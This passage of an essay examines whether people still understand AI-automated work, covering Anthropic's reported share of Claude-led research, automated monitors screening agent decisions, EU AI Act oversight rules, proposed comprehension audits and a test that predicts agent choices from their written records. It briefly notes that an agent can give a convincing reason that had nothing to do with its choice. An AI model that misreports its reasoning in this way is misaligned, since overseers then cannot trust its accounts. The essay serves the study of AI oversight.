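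Checks of this kind miss faults that don't interfere with the purpose. Suppose a user must be able to save a note, close the app and find the note again. The app would pass, and the screenshots would look the same, even if it also sent a copy of every note to a server that anyone could read.

A real example comes from another of Lumbroso's projects, a tool that frees disk space on the computers that run automatic tests for programmers. One option deletes the swap file, a part of the disk that a computer uses when its memory is full. This frees space, but a program may later run out of memory and fail in a way that seems unrelated to disk space. One user took "a couple of days" to trace such a failure to the option. Lumbroso decided to turn the option off by default.

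One could add "and don't break anything else" to the purpose. But to check that, the approver has to know what else could break, which requires the kind of knowledge she hoped to do without.

### When an AI leads AI research

AI companies' own research is a hard case for all of these arrangements. The results can be difficult to understand, the amount of work is enormous, and some of its goals, such as making a new model behave honestly, are hard to test and can't be checked from a screenshot.

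Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The company later reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through AL4 (the AI leads) to AL5 (the AI works without any human). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

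In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the definition of AL4, in which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that the definition doesn't require the human to understand.

A researcher could do all three without much understanding. Suppose she asks Claude to make a model's training more stable and supervises by watching a graph of the model's errors. When the graph jumps, she corrects course by telling Claude to try something else. When it stays smooth, she approves the change. She may not know what Claude changed, or whether it also made the model worse at something the graph doesn't measure. Another researcher might do the same job and understand every step, and both would count equally towards the 26%.

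Anthropic's method couldn't have told them apart either. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The result is Claude's judgment of who did the work, and it contains no information about what the staff could explain.

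People can't follow everything these agents do. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint adds that another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. There may be good reasons to pass on so few cases, but the monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so someone who sees only those 50 won't learn from them whether the week's experiments were sound.

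Some people at AI companies say they are losing track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These individual remarks don't show how common the experience is.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, whether or not the code showed traces of AI. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers paid less attention, or that the code was more verbose or needed less correction.

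AI may also be starting to decide what researchers investigate, a choice that defenders of purpose-level control could say people still make. According to The Decoder, Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a poor next step, and a recent Claude model suggested a better one in 64% of them. This result suggests that researchers will be tempted to defer to Claude about direction too, although it doesn't show that Claude chooses better in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong.

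In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say that someone oversees AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, which rules out a researcher who only watches the graph. The paper defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because it frees researchers' time and agents leave detailed logs. It could also widen the gap, because there is more work to review and researchers lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing it.

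### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can properly understand what the systems can and can't do. Those people must be able to notice when a system behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

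However, the article requires understanding of the AI system, not of the problem the system is working on. A recruiter might know that a hiring program does badly with career breaks and still not know why it rejected a particular applicant. As Bodkin and colleagues note, the article also doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't list ordinary coding agents as high-risk, and it largely exempts research on AI systems that aren't yet on the market. So Article 14 will probably do little for the Django engineer or Anthropic's researchers.

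A company might try to comply by giving overseers more explanations, but this can backfire. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that people given more explanatory information than they can process may give up trying to understand and either go by intuition or follow the AI's advice blindly.

### A minimum level of understanding

In 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a more direct requirement, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as based on the idea that people's understanding declines as automation increases, and that below some critical level their oversight becomes empty. Lin and colleagues would test people periodically without AI and have institutions take corrective action when someone falls below the threshold.

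There does seem to be such a level. Someone who doesn't know what an environment variable is can't oversee the repair of the Django fault, even if she reads every line. But the level must differ from task to task, and it may not be a sharp line. A reviewer who knows a lot about databases and nothing about security could oversee a database patch but not a security patch. To use the threshold, an institution has to decide what to ask, how well people must answer, and what happens if they can't. Bodkin and colleagues say that Lin and colleagues don't settle these matters for advanced AI research, and propose comprehension audits as a way to settle them.

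### Comprehension audits

In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it. The work might be a completed experiment, a new set of training data or a change to how a company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

The auditors first study the code, the results and the records of past decisions, without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to fill gaps in their knowledge. The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know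 what the researchers understood at the time.

Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of required understanding.

| Level | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

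The lowest level is a sensible concession. Researchers can't yet fully explain why large models behave as they do, so everyone would fail an audit that required such an explanation.

For each important aspect, at least one team member must be able to answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything. Members can trust one another, much as Hardwig's physicists do, but somebody checks that this trust ultimately rests on a person who knows. A team whose members had all deferred to the agent would fail the check.

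A team that fails an audit has to pause development of the work, and the company may not release anything that depends on that work, even for internal use, until the team has shown that it understands the work. A department that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

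Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case, which they drafted with an AI model. A team has a program that tries many ways of training a model, scores the results and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the leader says the program would leave it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program instead fills in any missing score with the median of the completed runs.

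This could be serious, because if three completed runs scored 60, 80 and 90 on a safety test, a run that crashed before taking the test would get 80 and rank above the run that scored 60. Nobody in the room knows whether the program has ever passed on a model this way, and the team fails. The team's ordinary records had looked healthy, with passing tests and a human review of every change. The gap appeared when the team had to predict what would happen under a changed condition.

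In a second fictional case, an engineer got a strange result, reran the test, got a normal result and reported that one. The engineer can name three possible causes, admits not knowing which was right, and concedes when pressed that there was no good reason to discard the first result. The auditors recommend more rigour but pass the team despite the poor reasoning, because the engineer understands what happened. I think this distinction is reasonable, since people would hide their mistakes if each one halted their work. It also means a pass doesn't certify that the work is correct.

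### Predicting what the agent would do

Lumbroso would test the written record of a decision instead of questioning the people who made it. He wants an agent to record, for every important choice it makes, what would have changed that choice. Suppose an agent has to decide how people stay logged in to a phone app. It could give each phone a digital pass that the system accepts without looking anything up, or have a central server check every request. It chooses the pass because that suits phone apps, and records that it would have chosen the server if security reviewers had insisted on being able to cut off a stolen login at the next request.

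The test gives only this record to a second reader who had no part in the decision. The examiner describes a change and asks her whether the agent would make the same choice. She should predict that the agent will switch to the server if the reviewers insist on an immediate cut-off, and that it will keep its choice if the app gets a new colour scheme. A harder case is the company adding a website alongside the phone app. The record doesn't cover this, but it includes the fact that the pass suits phones, so she should expect the agent to reconsider.

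The examiner then gives the original request to the same AI model in two new sessions, once unchanged and once with the change, without showing it the record. Comparing the model's two choices shows whether her prediction was right.

| | The agent changes its choice | The agent keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| The reader predicted a change | The record identified something the choice depends on | The stated condition may be made up, or the agent may have been right to ignore it |
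| The reader predicted no change | The record may have left out a reason, or the agent may be erratic | The choice was stable, as expected |

This is a better test than asking an agent to explain itself, because an agent can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Such a reason is more likely to fail when somebody changes the condition it mentions. But the test needs good records, which are apparently hard to write. Lumbroso audited ten of these conditions from his own projects. All ten gave the consequences of being wrong, such as losing a week on a new login system, and not what would have changed the decision, so a reader can't predict anything from them.

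He hasn't run the full test on any case yet, so nobody knows how well readers would do. As a test of approvers, it has two limits. First, the person who approved the login system might never have opened the record that the second reader understood so well. A company could deal with that by having the approver make the predictions herself. Second, the test measures whether someone can predict the agent, and an agent can be predictably wrong. An engineer who knew that her agent always edits the wrong file would score well, although that knowledge would be useful in her case.

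### Whether full review cancels the gains

All this takes time, and companies use AI largely to save time. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that saving time conflicts with oversight. They write about policing, where forces are considering AI for tasks such as summarising evidence. An officer who reads only the summary of a witness statement can't tell that it omits an important detail. To check, she has to read the statement and decide for herself what matters, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to do for her. Relins and Birks conclude that these tools can deliver the promised savings only to the extent that people relax their oversight, and they want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI operationally until there is better evidence about it.

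The argument is persuasive for summaries and assessments, but it holds only where checking takes nearly as much work as doing. That isn't true of factorisation, and it isn't always true of code. Even the officer saves the time she would have spent writing the summary. So full review cancels more of the gains for some tasks than for others, and probably most of them for open-ended work.

Review's share of the work also grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI writes ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100. If AI writes instantly, the project still takes 20 hours, all of it review. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached it, with human code review now the constraint. At that point a company can go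 faster only by reviewing less or reviewing more quickly.

### Checking a sample

Comprehension audits avoid most of the cost by examining only some of the work. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues use this to work out how many audits a company needs.

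| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly expose a company where one project in four would fail, but they are less good at finding a smaller problem. If one project in ten would fail, there is still about a one in six chance that all seventeen audited projects pass. Even if they all pass, the auditors would learn little about any particular project they didn't examine, and that project could be the one that matters. So auditors would also choose some projects because they are important or because there are signs that nobody looked at them closely.

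For a first trial, Bodkin and colleagues propose 22 audits over three months. They estimate about 1,000 hours of work for the auditors and 150 for the company's staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. This seems a small amount of work for a company with 30,000 agents. Finding auditors may be harder, because they need to know the field as well as the people they question do. No company has tried it yet, and the trial itself couldn't halt any work.

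### Coaching for the test

People who know they may be examined will prepare for it. The rule that one person per topic is enough would allow a team to have one member study the agent's design documents and do all the talking. Short notice makes cramming harder, and follow-up questions make it harder to rely on rehearsed answers.

Some of this preparation would be welcome. If the team member studies until she can say what happens to a run that stops early, she understands the program, and the company is better off than when nobody did. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions showed less automation bias. Coaching does harm when the auditors become predictable, because a team that knows which questions to expect can learn just the answers, as the boy learned "faulty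 wiring".

The stakes add to the temptation. Bodkin and colleagues want a blameless process in which nobody's career suffers for a wrong answer. But a failed audit could delay a release worth a lot of money, and coworkers will know whose answer caused the delay. The auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or could end their access.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own employees', and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Evaluators with this access could conduct comprehension audits, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand their work.
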